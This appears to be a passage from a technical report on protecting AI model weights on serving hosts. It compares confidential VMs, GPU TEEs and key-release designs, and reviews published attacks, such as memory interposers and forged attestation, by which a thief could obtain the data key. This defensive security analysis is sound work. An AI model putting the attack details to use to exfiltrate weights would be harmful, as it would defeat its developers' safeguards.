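| Download agent | Root on the host; other programs with permission to read the files; anyone who gets the disk, if it has no encryption of its own | Files on disk, disk snapshots, backups; page cache |
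| Serving program in ordinary memory | Root on the host; a cloud administrator who can read the host's memory | Swap, core dumps, snapshots of the host's memory |
| Confidential VM | Root and other privileged software inside the VM; anyone who can read the accelerator's memory or its connection, if these lack protection | Swap and core dumps, if the VM writes them to an unencrypted disk |
| Accelerator | Programs and firmware on the accelerator | Dumps of accelerator memory, if debugging is on; weights moved back to main memory |

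Only the last two options keep out the host's administrators.

The copies in the last column are easy to overlook because nobody makes them on purpose. Linux uses spare memory as a *page cache*, which keeps recently read file data to speed up repeat reads. If a download agent has written decrypted files to disk, the page cache can hold plaintext weights even after the serving program has exited. If the disk holds only ciphertext and the serving program decrypts it in its own memory, the page cache holds only ciphertext.

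*Swap* is disk space where the operating system moves data when memory runs short. A *core dump* is a file containing a crashed program's memory. Some companies automatically upload these files to a central store where many engineers can read them. A *snapshot* of a virtual machine can save its memory along with its disk. Any of these can also contain the data key.

In a confidential VM, an outsider who takes a snapshot gets encrypted memory. But the host usually supplies the VM's disk, so swap and core dumps can still carry plaintext out of the TEE. The company can turn both off, or encrypt the disk with a key that exists only in the VM's protected memory.

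### Getting weights into a protected accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for accelerators with their own TEE. In one, *end-to-end delivery*, only the accelerator can use the data key. It either generates the key or gets it from a KMS that has verified the accelerator's attestation. The CPU passes along ciphertext it can't read, so the host software doesn't need a TEE.

In *two-stage delivery*, the CPU also has a TEE. A program inside it decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. Host administrators see only ciphertext, but a bug in the CPU program can still leak the weights.

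End-to-end delivery leaves less software to trust, but the accelerator must be able to read the encrypted file format and prove its state to the KMS. It must also reject programs that would export the weights, because an attacker who controlled the host could otherwise submit one. If every host in the example fleet had eight accelerators and each accelerator fetched its own key, the 500 daily replacements would cause 4,000 key releases instead of 500.

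Accelerators without a TEE receive the weights unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two weaker fallbacks for them. Hardware on the host can allow only the CPU's TEE to reach the accelerator, or the company can treat the whole VM, including the accelerator, as the protected area.

NVIDIA's documents for its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and its newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, describe two-stage delivery. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that when the driver in the confidential VM starts, it agrees on a session key with the firmware on the GPU. This key protects traffic between them and is separate from the data key.

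Suppose a host in the example fleet has eight B200 GPUs and is loading one 16 MiB chunk of weights:

1. The encrypted chunk arrives over the network in memory that the VM shares with the host. The VM copies it into private memory, which the host can't read.
2. The loader checks the chunk's tag and decrypts it with the data key. The plaintext is now in the VM's private memory, which the CPU protects with its own encryption.
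3. The GPU driver, also inside the VM, encrypts the weights with the session key and puts the result in a *bounce buffer*, a staging area in shared memory. It needs this area because the GPU can't read the VM's private memory.
4. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. It checks the new tag, decrypts the weights, and stores them in protected GPU memory.

The driver moves the data in small pieces. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 517 KB per piece for traffic from the GPU to the CPU. At that size, a 16 MiB chunk would need 33 pieces.

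Root on the host can read only ciphertext from the bounce buffer. Both ends count the messages and use the count as the nonce, so the GPU rejects replayed messages as well as altered ones. The session keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

Confidential mode also closes other ways into the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the server's remote-management processor can read little more than the card's health, and the hardware debugging port stops working. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, because their readings could reveal what it is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in this mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes for its confidential-computing software (2025).

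A newer standard called TDISP would let the GPU read the VM's private memory directly, with hardware encrypting the traffic on the PCIe connection. This would remove the bounce buffer, but the program in the VM would still decrypt the weights with the data key, so TDISP alone does not provide end-to-end delivery. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that this support was not yet shipping for their system.

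### Is accelerator memory encrypted?

Published accounts disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid say they do. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says the weights are in plaintext there, and that the hardware only controls who may read them.

For Hopper, NVIDIA's description fits the second account. In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and hardware firewalls stop the CPU and other GPUs from reading it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that data is encrypted on every path into and out of the GPU and decrypted when it arrives in protected memory. But one sentence in their paper mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may have caused some of the confusion.

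NVIDIA states in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The notes don't mention this encryption for the B200, which is also a Blackwell GPU, or for any Hopper GPU. The position of the memory could explain the difference. NVIDIA describes the H100, a Hopper GPU, as having its memory and GPU chip in a single package, so there is no wiring between them on the circuit board to tap. The B200 most likely shields its memory without encrypting it, but the only basis for this inference is that the release notes don't mention encryption for it.

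Shielding is enough to stop an administrator with root on the host if the firewalls work. Encryption would also help against someone who got past the firewalls through a firmware flaw or read the memory chips directly. NVIDIA's threat model covers simple physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe connection, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

### Links between accelerators

The example model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the GPUs on each host must exchange data while serving. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection for this exchange, is protected differently in the two generations.

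Hopper has two confidential modes. One gives a confidential VM a single GPU, so there is no GPU-to-GPU traffic to protect. The other, Protected PCIe, gives the VM all eight GPUs in a server but leaves NVLink unencrypted. According to a summary on NVIDIA's announcement page, NVIDIA left out the encryption to improve performance. Jain and colleagues describe NVLink as encrypted on both generations, which is wrong for Hopper's Protected PCIe mode.

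Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described this for up to eight GPUs in one VM, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month still allowed only one B200 per VM. A user later reported in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption under a newer driver.

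| | Hopper | Blackwell B200 | Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Shielded from outside access | Shielded; NVIDIA doesn't say it is encrypted | Traffic to the memory chips is encrypted |
| NVLink with several GPUs in one VM | Not encrypted | Encrypted, with a recent driver | Release notes of August 2025 allow only one GPU per VM |

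Hopper's unencrypted NVLink exposes users' data more than it exposes weights. During serving, GPUs mainly exchange intermediate results, while each GPU's share of the weights stays in its own memory. Weights cross NVLink only if the loader or serving program copies them between GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a larger protected area in the Vera Rubin NVL72 system, covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Jain and colleagues point out that the hardware protection still ends at the edge of the rack. If a company splits a model across racks, its own software has to encrypt the traffic between them.

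### CloakLM and Tessera

Two designs from 2026 are meant to protect weights already in memory. CloakLM scrambles the location of weights in GPU memory, and Tessera keeps weights encrypted in memory until the accelerator reads them.

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for an attacker who can copy raw GPU memory but doesn't control the host. Serving programs normally store weights in long, continuous stretches, which makes a raw copy easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2 MB memory pages, while keeping the layout orderly for the serving program. It also sends dummy traffic over PCIe to slow down anyone trying to copy the memory through it.

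In tests on NVIDIA L40S GPUs, the attack recovered up to 11 GB of weights from ordinary memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it failed in the same time on models as small as 64 MB. CloakLM's scrambling took 1.6 to 3 seconds and hardly changed serving speed.

The attack pieced the weights together by trying different orders of the memory segments until the model gave a known correct answer. Scattering defeats this approach but leaves each page readable. If the company had fine-tuned an openly published model, a thief could match each page against the original instead of guessing the order. Jain and colleagues describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They also trust the host, which holds the layout map, so CloakLM doesn't protect against an attacker with root access, the threat that concerns supporters of attested release.

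Tessera is a design for phones and other edge devices, whose CPU and AI accelerator share memory. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) used root access on one such device, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, to copy every weight of three small models from shared memory without exploiting any bug.

Tessera puts a decryption engine between main memory and the accelerator. The developer encrypts the model key for one device, and a secure part of that device's chip passes the key to the engine. When the accelerator requests 64 bytes of weights, the engine computes the pseudorandom stream needed to decrypt them while the memory is still fetching the ciphertext. Plaintext appears only in the accelerator's small on-chip memory, and hardware erases it before another program takes over. This is end-to-end delivery, and it also keeps plaintext weights out of main memory.

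Naskar projects that the engine would deliver 98.4% of the memory's full speed, or 22.1 GB per second, but nobody has built the chip. The projection uses software decryption as a stand-in for the engine. On the fastest machine tested, computing the stream for 64 bytes took 4.2 nanoseconds and fetching them took 71.6, so the stream would be ready before the data arrived. But computing the stream for one request at a time would yield only 15 GB per second, so the engine would have to work on several requests at once to reach the projected speed, as Naskar intends.

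A data-centre GPU reads its memory at several terabytes per second, over a hundred times faster than Tessera's projected rate. Jain and colleagues think decrypting on every read would slow such a GPU too much. NVIDIA can encrypt a GPU's memory traffic in at least one product, the RTX PRO 6000, but that doesn't establish whether it could do so at the speed of a B200.

### What protection costs during serving

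Two sets of measurements from 2026 compare Blackwell servers with and without confidential computing. One is by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential AI, which sells software for attested machines, and the other is by NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs. Both companies have an interest in the result.

Asad and Grunseid used one server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel CPU that supports confidential VMs. They ran the same models from the same disks and changed only the confidential-computing settings. NVIDIA tested a B300 server, also with an Intel confidential VM. Both tests used SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

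| Test | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, 8 GPUs, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| The same, with 4 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| The same, with 8 GPUs and answers of only 256 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7 | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 1 GPU, unmodified SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | 34% to 39% |
| NVIDIA, prompts of 1,024 tokens | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 2.0% to 7.5% |
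| NVIDIA, prompts of 8,192 tokens | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1.0% to 3.6% |

The large slowdowns come mostly from communication, since calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. A serving program sends the GPU many small pieces of work, and confidential mode encrypts the commands. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one piece took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In an artificial test with 181 submissions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Bundling the step into a single submission reduced the slowdown to 4%.

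Unmodified SGLang lost more than a third of its throughput in confidential mode because the GPU had to wait while the CPU read each new token. With 64 simultaneous requests, the average time per token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. Patches that move this reading into the background cut the loss to between zero and 1.2% in most tests. This comparison exaggerates the patches' benefit because those tests used a 72-billion-parameter model, which fixed delays affect less than the 8-billion-parameter model in the unpatched test. However, Asad and Grunseid also report that the patches brought one single-GPU server's time per token back to normal.

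Encrypting NVLink reduced the speed of large transfers between GPUs by 10% to 18%, and software can't remove this overhead. It matters most while the model processes a prompt, when the GPUs exchange the most data, so it is a smaller share of the total response time when the answer is long.

NVIDIA found that the median time per output token rose by 0.9% to 8.1%. Its table has no figures for the time to the first token, although NVIDIA introduces the table as including them. NVIDIA also describes performance as "up to 98%" of normal, but its results range from 92.5% to 99%.

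These results are better than the older estimates cited by Jain and colleagues, which put the added latency of confidential computing at about 10% to 20%. Even so, the example company would need about 155 more hosts to serve the same traffic with a 3% loss, and about 405 more with a 7.5% loss.

### What protection costs during loading

Neither company measured how long a confidential host takes to start. NVIDIA tested only steady serving. Asad and Grunseid measured CPU-to-GPU copying speed but not the time to start the confidential VM or complete attestation.

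Encrypted copies reached about 10 GB per second in one test and only 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. The paper doesn't explain why its two encrypted tests differ. The table applies these speeds to the example model, with 125 GB going to each of eight GPUs. The second row assumes that copies to different GPUs don't slow one another down.

| Copying 1 TB to eight GPUs | No encryption | Encrypted, 10 GB/s | Encrypted, 3.5 GB/s |
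|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU at a time | 19 seconds | 100 seconds | 286 seconds |
| All GPUs at once | 2.4 seconds | 12.5 seconds | 36 seconds |

A host in the example fleet needs at least 100 seconds to download the model and can copy weights to the GPUs during the download. If it fills all eight GPUs at once, encrypted copying keeps up with the download, even at its slower speed. If it fills them one at a time at 3.5 GB per second, loading takes 186 seconds longer.

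Using more CPU threads per GPU doesn't help. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver encrypts on about one CPU core per GPU, and that speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second with 16 threads. A loader written to use many threads on ordinary hosts could therefore be slower on confidential ones.

Slower loading uses little capacity unless hosts are very short-lived. With 500 replacements a day, an extra 186 seconds each adds up to 26 host-hours, or roughly one extra host. If starting the VM and checking its attestation added ten minutes to each replacement, the company would need three or four more hosts. Slower loading would use as much capacity as a 3% loss during serving only if hosts lasted less than two hours, and hosts in this fleet last ten days on average.

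The delay matters more during a surge in traffic or after an outage, when customers wait for new hosts to finish loading. It also reduces the advantage of restarting on the same machine. A host with the files already in memory could fill its GPUs in a few seconds without encryption but would need 12.5 to 36 seconds with it, plus any time to decrypt the files themselves.

Restarting can also force a GPU reset. According to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), if the GPU driver shuts down, the session keys are lost and the GPU must erase its memory before it can start another session. The guide advises operators to keep the driver running even when no program is using the GPU.

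Copying weights between hosts also becomes harder. On ordinary servers, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU, but NVIDIA doesn't support this in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across to the other host's CPU, and from there to the other GPU. If a new host gets its weights this way, both hosts have to use the slow encrypted connection between CPU and GPU. The company can avoid the slow transfer on the sending host by keeping the encrypted files in a cache and sending those instead.

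### What would settle the dispute

The measurements support the claim that well-configured Blackwell servers can serve large models confidentially with a performance loss of a few percent. How much confidential computing slows the startup of a host is still mostly unknown. An independent laboratory could time a terabyte-scale model from the launch of the VM to the first response, with confidential computing on and off. It would need to report separate times for starting the VM, completing attestation, decrypting the files and copying them to the GPUs, because a company can improve only some of these.

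A useful test would also start hundreds of hosts at once, as happens when the company releases a new model version, to show whether the key broker or the network becomes the bottleneck. Models that span several hosts need a separate test, because the single-server results don't include the extra step of sending data through the CPU.

NVIDIA could help clarify who can read the weights by stating whether the B200 encrypts its memory. A larger change would be to build a data-centre accelerator that supports end-to-end delivery and receives the data key itself. An attacker who had broken into the serving program on the CPU would then see only ciphertext, as long as the accelerator blocked programs that export the weights.

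## How the wrong party can pass the release check

Protecting the memory of a serving host doesn't help if the KMS or key broker gives the data key to someone else, who can then decrypt any copy of the files. The simplest cause is a mistake in the release rules, which can happen with or without attestation. People with authority over the rules can also abuse that authority. Attested release also depends on evidence from hardware, and researchers have shown that they can forge some of that evidence.

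### A second way to the key

The faulty key policy that Trail of Bits published in August 2026, described earlier, has one statement for the whole AWS account (S1) and another for the attested enclave (S2).

AWS allows a request if any statement permits it and none forbids it:

`allowed = (S1 or S2) and not D`

The first statement in the key policy allows requests from any role in the account whose own permissions include the key. The word "root" in that statement is misleading because it refers to the whole account. The second statement allows requests from the enclave's role if the measurement is correct. Only the second statement mentions the measurement, so it can't restrict a request that the first already allows. Unless an explicit deny blocks it, a backup role with broad KMS permissions could decrypt the model's data key from any machine without an attestation. The first statement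 covers every KMS operation, so a role with enough permissions of its own could also rewrite the policy.

Trail of Bits suggests two possible corrections. The company can replace the whole account in the first statement with one administrator role that isn't allowed to decrypt, or it can add an explicit ban for everyone except the root user. The ban must also exempt the enclave's role, or no host will get a key.

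A policy can also expose the data key by allowing ReEncrypt, an operation that doesn't look like decryption. ReEncrypt unwraps a data key inside the KMS and wraps it again under another wrapping key. Trail of Bits notes that ReEncrypt doesn't support attestation. A role allowed to use it on the company's wrapping key could rewrap the data key under a wrapping key the role controls, then decrypt it.

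The company can look for these gaps by sending requests that should fail, such as having each role in the account request decryption without an attestation. AWS takes time to apply policy changes across its systems, so a test immediately after a correction may give the wrong result.

### Authority over the rules

Anyone who can change what the check accepts can pass it. Several people or teams may have this power without being listed as users of the key.

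| Who controls | How they could get the data key |
|---|---|
| The key policy | Let a role decrypt without an attestation |
| The reference values | Approve a program that sends out the key |
| The image-signing key, if the policy accepts a signer | Sign such a program |
| The root certificates that the verifier trusts | Make the verifier accept invented hardware |
| The broker's software or its credentials | Copy keys as they pass through, or request them from the KMS |

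They would still need the encrypted files, so this authority is equivalent to having the data key, which falls short of having the weights.

Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the party that runs key release doesn't administer hosts or VMs by default. Without that separation, one person could approve a malicious program and then start it.

*Key Release*, an online guide to confidential computing, grades designs by how strictly they check a request, from K0, where credentials alone are enough, to K4, where the key service checks the exact measurements and confirms that the key will go to the attested session. The guide places AWS's built-in check at K2 because customers can't audit how Amazon verifies the attestation. The grades don't cover who can edit the rules. If one administrator can add a measurement alone, anyone who takes over that administrator's account can approve their own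 software and get the key, even from a K4 broker.

Logging makes abuse easier to discover. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* calls for sending each release decision to the security monitoring system, with the image's hash, the policy version and the reason for any refusal. A key release under an unfamiliar policy version would stand out among the example fleet's 500 routine releases a day, but the thief would already have the key by the time anyone saw the log entry.

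### Policies that nobody can change

A company can remove one of these powers by forbidding every role from editing the key policy. AWS has a safety check against such lockouts, which the operator must explicitly bypass.

This adds work whenever the software changes. Suppose the example company's policy names the exact serving image, and the company releases a new image every week. It can't add the new image's measurement to the existing policy, so each week it has to create a new wrapping key in each of its three regions, or 156 a year, and wrap the model key again under each one.

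To wrap the model key for a new enclave image, some machine must first have the unwrapped key. The company could build the wrapping step into each approved image, so that the old image wraps the key for the next one. It could also keep a copy of the model key offline, but then it would have another copy to protect. Using ReEncrypt would require an exception to the attestation rule.

The company can avoid this work by naming the image's signer instead. But whoever holds the signing key then has the authority that the company wanted to remove from the policy, and the company can never withdraw an old signed image with a known flaw.

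Even with an unchangeable policy, some role has to be able to delete the wrapping key. An attacker with that role could delete the key and make every data key wrapped under it unrecoverable, unless the company has another copy. The example fleet would then lose a tenth of its hosts each day because no replacement could load the model. Trail of Bits recommends requiring multi-factor login for deletion, setting a waiting period long enough to respond, and raising an alarm when someone schedules a deletion.

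AWS Support can restore a default KMS policy after a lockout, but Trail of Bits doesn't know how AWS authenticates such requests. Trail of Bits suggests monitoring policy changes publicly but knows of no public log of KMS policies that outsiders can verify. An enclave can also check the current policy against an approved hash before it requests a key. This detects earlier changes, but an insider can still edit the policy after the check.

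### Emergency access

Operators need a way to recover a failing service quickly, often called *break-glass* access. If this access skipped the release check, an attacker could cause an outage or steal an operator's account to use it.

NVIDIA's rule lets an operator restore the service in an emergency without gaining access to the weights. The operator may restart, delete, move or replace a pod, but doesn't get unencrypted keys or a way to log in to the protected workload. If the repair changes a measured component, the broker stops releasing keys to the workload until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement.

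Reviewing serving images before approval slows urgent fixes. Suppose a serious flaw forces the example company to withdraw its approved image, and reviewing the replacement takes six hours. About 125 hosts would leave the fleet in that time, and no new host could get the key, so the fleet would lose 2.5% of its capacity. That loss is tolerable on an ordinary day but harmful if the company is also recovering from a regional outage. The company can reduce the delay by having reviewers on call or by approving a simple fallback image in advance.

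### What an AWS attestation leaves open

An AWS attestation stays valid for five minutes and isn't tied to the rest of the request, so an attacker on the host can reuse it in other requests. The attacker can't read the replies, but the enclave may accept a valid reply to a request it didn't send.

Trail of Bits warns that an attacker could collect several such replies and use them to confuse the enclave's program. The attacker could also change the wrapping key's identifier in the request and change it back in the reply, so a check of the identifier would still pass. AWS encrypts the data key in its reply with AES-CBC, which, unlike AES-GCM, has no authentication tag to reveal changes.

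These attacks fail if the enclave starts the TLS connection itself and has Amazon's root certificate built into its image. The host still relays the traffic, but it can't see the attestation, copy it into another request or alter the reply.

Even with TLS, the host can see when the enclave contacts the KMS, and the order and size of their messages. This reveals little if the program only fetches one model key at start-up.

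### Attacks on the hardware

Intel and AMD make the most common TEEs in servers. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole VMs. In 2025, university researchers attacked all three with an *interposer*, a small device between the processor and the memory modules.

The attacks exploit the way these TEEs encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that identical data at the same address produces identical ciphertext under the same key. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier SGX for PCs didn't have this weakness, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel changed the design to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

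KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, an attack that makes protected memory accessible through addresses the attacker controls. KU Leuven says the attack needs only limited access to a server's motherboard and leaves no trace. SecurityWeek reports that members of the team had already broken AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD introduced software fixes for that earlier attack, but the fixes don't stop Battering RAM.

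Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack that only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how they used it to extract an SGX attestation key. In TEE.fail, they extended the work to newer servers. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

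*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, requiring no interposer, on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The attack recovered the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

| Attack | Systems | Access and equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Physical access; under €50 | Access to protected memory; on Intel, this can expose attestation keys |
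| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical access; under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential VM |
| Attack on EPYC Milan, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only | The seed behind the attestation keys |

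None of these results demonstrates the theft of model weights. The closest example is an attack by Chuang and colleagues on Secret, a blockchain system whose participating machines share one master key. They extracted one machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. A serving fleet is similar in that 5,000 hosts all receive the same model key.

The chip makers don't dispute the results, but they say their products were never meant to stop this kind of attacker. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and would not list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It says a memory-integrity feature on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it makes no such claim for attacks that only read memory traffic.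 Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th and 5th Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected but treats physical attacks as out of scope.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that such physical attacks are outside its threat model and that it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks, along with side channels.

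One of RAND's conditions for using confidential computing at its top two security levels was that the TEE protect against physical attack. Intel's and AMD's current designs don't meet that condition, by the companies' own account.

### Why one extracted key is enough

In the notation used earlier, a genuine chip's evidence is:

`E = Sign(H, m, hash(n, pk))`

H is the chip's signing key, m is the measurement, n is the broker's nonce, and pk is the public key that will be used to encrypt the data key. The broker can check the signature, but it can't observe the chip measuring the software. The check depends on the assumption that only a genuine chip running in its protected mode can use H.

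A thief who has the signing key can produce a valid signed statement on any computer. The thief includes the approved measurement, which isn't secret, the broker's fresh nonce, and their own public key. Every check succeeds, and the broker encrypts the data key for the thief. The nonce and the public key prevent someone from reusing or redirecting a genuine statement, but they don't help when the thief can sign a new one.

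Installing every update doesn't solve this either. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines whose official status was "UpToDate", so a broker that refused outdated firmware would still have accepted their evidence.

The same method defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. The researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, while their workload ran without any TEE protection. Intel recommends checking the CPU and GPU together, but this only works if the CPU's evidence can be trusted. Linking the two with a nonce doesn't help if the thief controls the CPU's signing key and can get a real GPU to sign that nonce.

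Amazon signs attestations for Nitro Enclaves through its own system, so an attacker can't forge them with a key taken from an Intel or AMD chip. The company instead relies on Amazon to keep that system secure.

If the broker also requires the company's credentials, a thief with forged evidence still needs those credentials and the encrypted files, so attested release is no weaker than a simple identity check. An attacker with root on a serving host but no access inside its TEE already has both. Attestation was supposed to keep the data key from this attacker, but one extracted signing key is enough to forge the evidence that releases the key.

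The difficulty of the attack also depends on whose machine the thief targets. Breaking into one of the example company's servers means getting past a data centre's guards, locks and cameras, and *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres resist these attacks better for this reason. The break-in may also take a host out of service, though its absence might go unnoticed in a fleet that replaces 500 hosts a day.

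Those precautions don't help if the broker accepts any genuine Intel machine. The thief can buy a server, extract its attestation key outside the data centre and use it to impersonate one of the company's hosts. To prevent this, the broker has to know which physical machines belong to the fleet. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved CPUs in secure locations. The thief would then have to extract a key from a machine on the list, which means getting past the data centre's security.

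A company that owns its servers can compile this list when it installs them. If it rents servers, the provider may take each replacement from a much larger pool, so the list has to cover every machine in that pool. The company could also remove a machine from the list once it suspected that someone had stolen the machine's attestation key, but it couldn't tell from a valid signature whether the machine or a thief had made it.

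### Approved software that leaks the weights

An attacker can also exploit a flaw or an export function in the approved program without attacking the hardware, because a correct measurement doesn't show that the program is safe.

Trail of Bits found that Amazon's C toolkit for connecting Nitro Enclaves to the KMS contained vulnerabilities that could let the host attack the enclave. An enclave built with the toolkit would have had a correct measurement and received its data key, and an attacker could then have exploited the flaw. Trail of Bits advises developers to use other libraries.

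NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code or a malicious VM image from the model provider. When a company serves its own model, the provider is another team in that company. Someone who can insert code before review may not need any authority over the broker to pass the release check.

Operators often want to return to an earlier version if a new one fails, but keeping old images approved adds to the risk. If the example company accepts its four most recent serving images, an attacker who can choose which image to start needs a flaw in only one of them. Withdrawing approval for each old image soon after a rollout gives the attacker fewer images to choose from, but it also leaves operators fewer versions to return to in an emergency.

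Before approving an image, reviewers could examine every function that can write to a network, disk or log. The serving program needs as much scrutiny as the loader because both handle plaintext weights.

### What the manifest's 91 tests cover

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the signed release policy that lists accepted software for a model, comes with 91 public tests. Help Net Security reports that they are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE writes in an Agentic AI Foundation article that the tests cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model is running, and the history of derived models.

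Siddique describes a run in which all 91 tests passed. In a related example, the broker released a placeholder key for an approved measurement but refused to release one for a changed measurement because it wasn't on the approved list. Other developers can use such tests to find programming errors in their own versions of the broker.

The tests use artificial certificates instead of chip makers' certificates, and they don't cryptographically verify GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python process. Siddique calls the results a self-test by the reference software and says they aren't independent certification.

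OPAQUE says it tried the key exchange separately on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The trials suggest that the exchange works with attestation evidence from real hardware, and the matching builds make it harder to hide a change in the published software. Neither tests what happens when a thief has an extracted attestation key. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the signer is the key's rightful holder or a thief, and that OPAQUE acknowledges the published physical attacks.

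A company that adopted the manifest would still have to test its own policy, because it could pass the public tests even if the broker's administrator had too much power. It could, for example, try requests that use an old manifest, come from an unknown machine, lack a GPU report or use a role that should have no access.

### What would settle the dispute

Independent laboratories could test complete systems under realistic conditions. One team would set up a host with current CPUs and GPUs, a normal release policy and typical data-centre security. A second team would try to obtain the data key, once with root access alone and once with a limited period of physical access. The results should include how long the host was out of service and whether anyone noticed. Published equipment prices show that the attacks are affordable, but they don't show how difficult the attacks would be inside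 a guarded building.

Better physical protection would require changes to the processors. Chuang and colleagues want memory encryption that produces different ciphertext when a program writes the same value again, but they say making this work for large amounts of memory needs more research. Intel has told them it can't fix current CPUs with an update. Until new hardware is available, a company can restrict who opens its servers and refuse to release keys to a server after unexplained maintenance.

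Proof of location would address attacks on machines outside the company's control. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for those machines. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to provide assurance that a confidential VM is running in a data centre. Secret Labs, which develops Secret, says physical access is "essentially impossible" in its cloud environments. It supports an industry initiative, also called Proof of Cloud, that checks where new providers' hardware comes from.

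A useful test of these schemes would be to move an approved server to another building and see whether the broker still accepts it. Testers should also try using that server's attestation key on a different machine. Even a successful scheme would depend on whoever vouches for the location. A company with its own data centres can vouch for its servers itself, but a company that rents servers must trust its cloud provider for part of the check. Proof of location also wouldn't stop a software-only attack like the one on EPYC Milan, because such an attack can work without moving the server.

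## What caching keys on serving hosts gains and costs

*Caching* a data key means keeping the unwrapped copy for later use. For model weights, the main reason to cache is to let serving hosts restart during a KMS outage, which they can't do if they erase the key after loading the weights. Operators also cache keys to stay within limits on KMS requests and to save time and money, but these are weak reasons for model weights.

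### How many requests a restart makes

If the example company restarts all 5,000 hosts over ten minutes and each host uses the KMS to unwrap 200 file keys, the KMS receives 1,000,000 requests, or about 1,667 a second. If each host instead requests one model key and unwraps the file keys itself, that falls to 5,000 requests, or about 8 a second.

Cloud providers set limits per region. If hosts were spread evenly over three regions, each region's KMS would receive 556 requests a second in the first case and 3 in the second. The table compares the larger load with the default limits in AWS's *Request quotas*, Google Cloud's *Quotas* and Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault service limits*. Microsoft's Key Vault figure dates from May 2024. Microsoft sets no request limit for Managed HSM, its service with dedicated hardware modules, and publishes the speeds it measured instead.

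| Service and type of key | Default limit per second | Three regions, 556 a second each | One region, 1,667 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, standard keys | 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the region | Within | Within |
| AWS KMS, custom key store | 1,800 | Within | Just within |
| Google Cloud KMS, software keys | 1,000 | Within | Over |
| Google Cloud KMS, hardware keys | 500 | Over | Over |
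| Google Cloud KMS, external keys | 100 | Over | Over |
| Azure Key Vault, hardware keys (2,048-bit RSA) | 200 per vault | Over | Over |
| Azure Managed HSM, 256-bit AES keys | About 2,200, measured | Within | Within |

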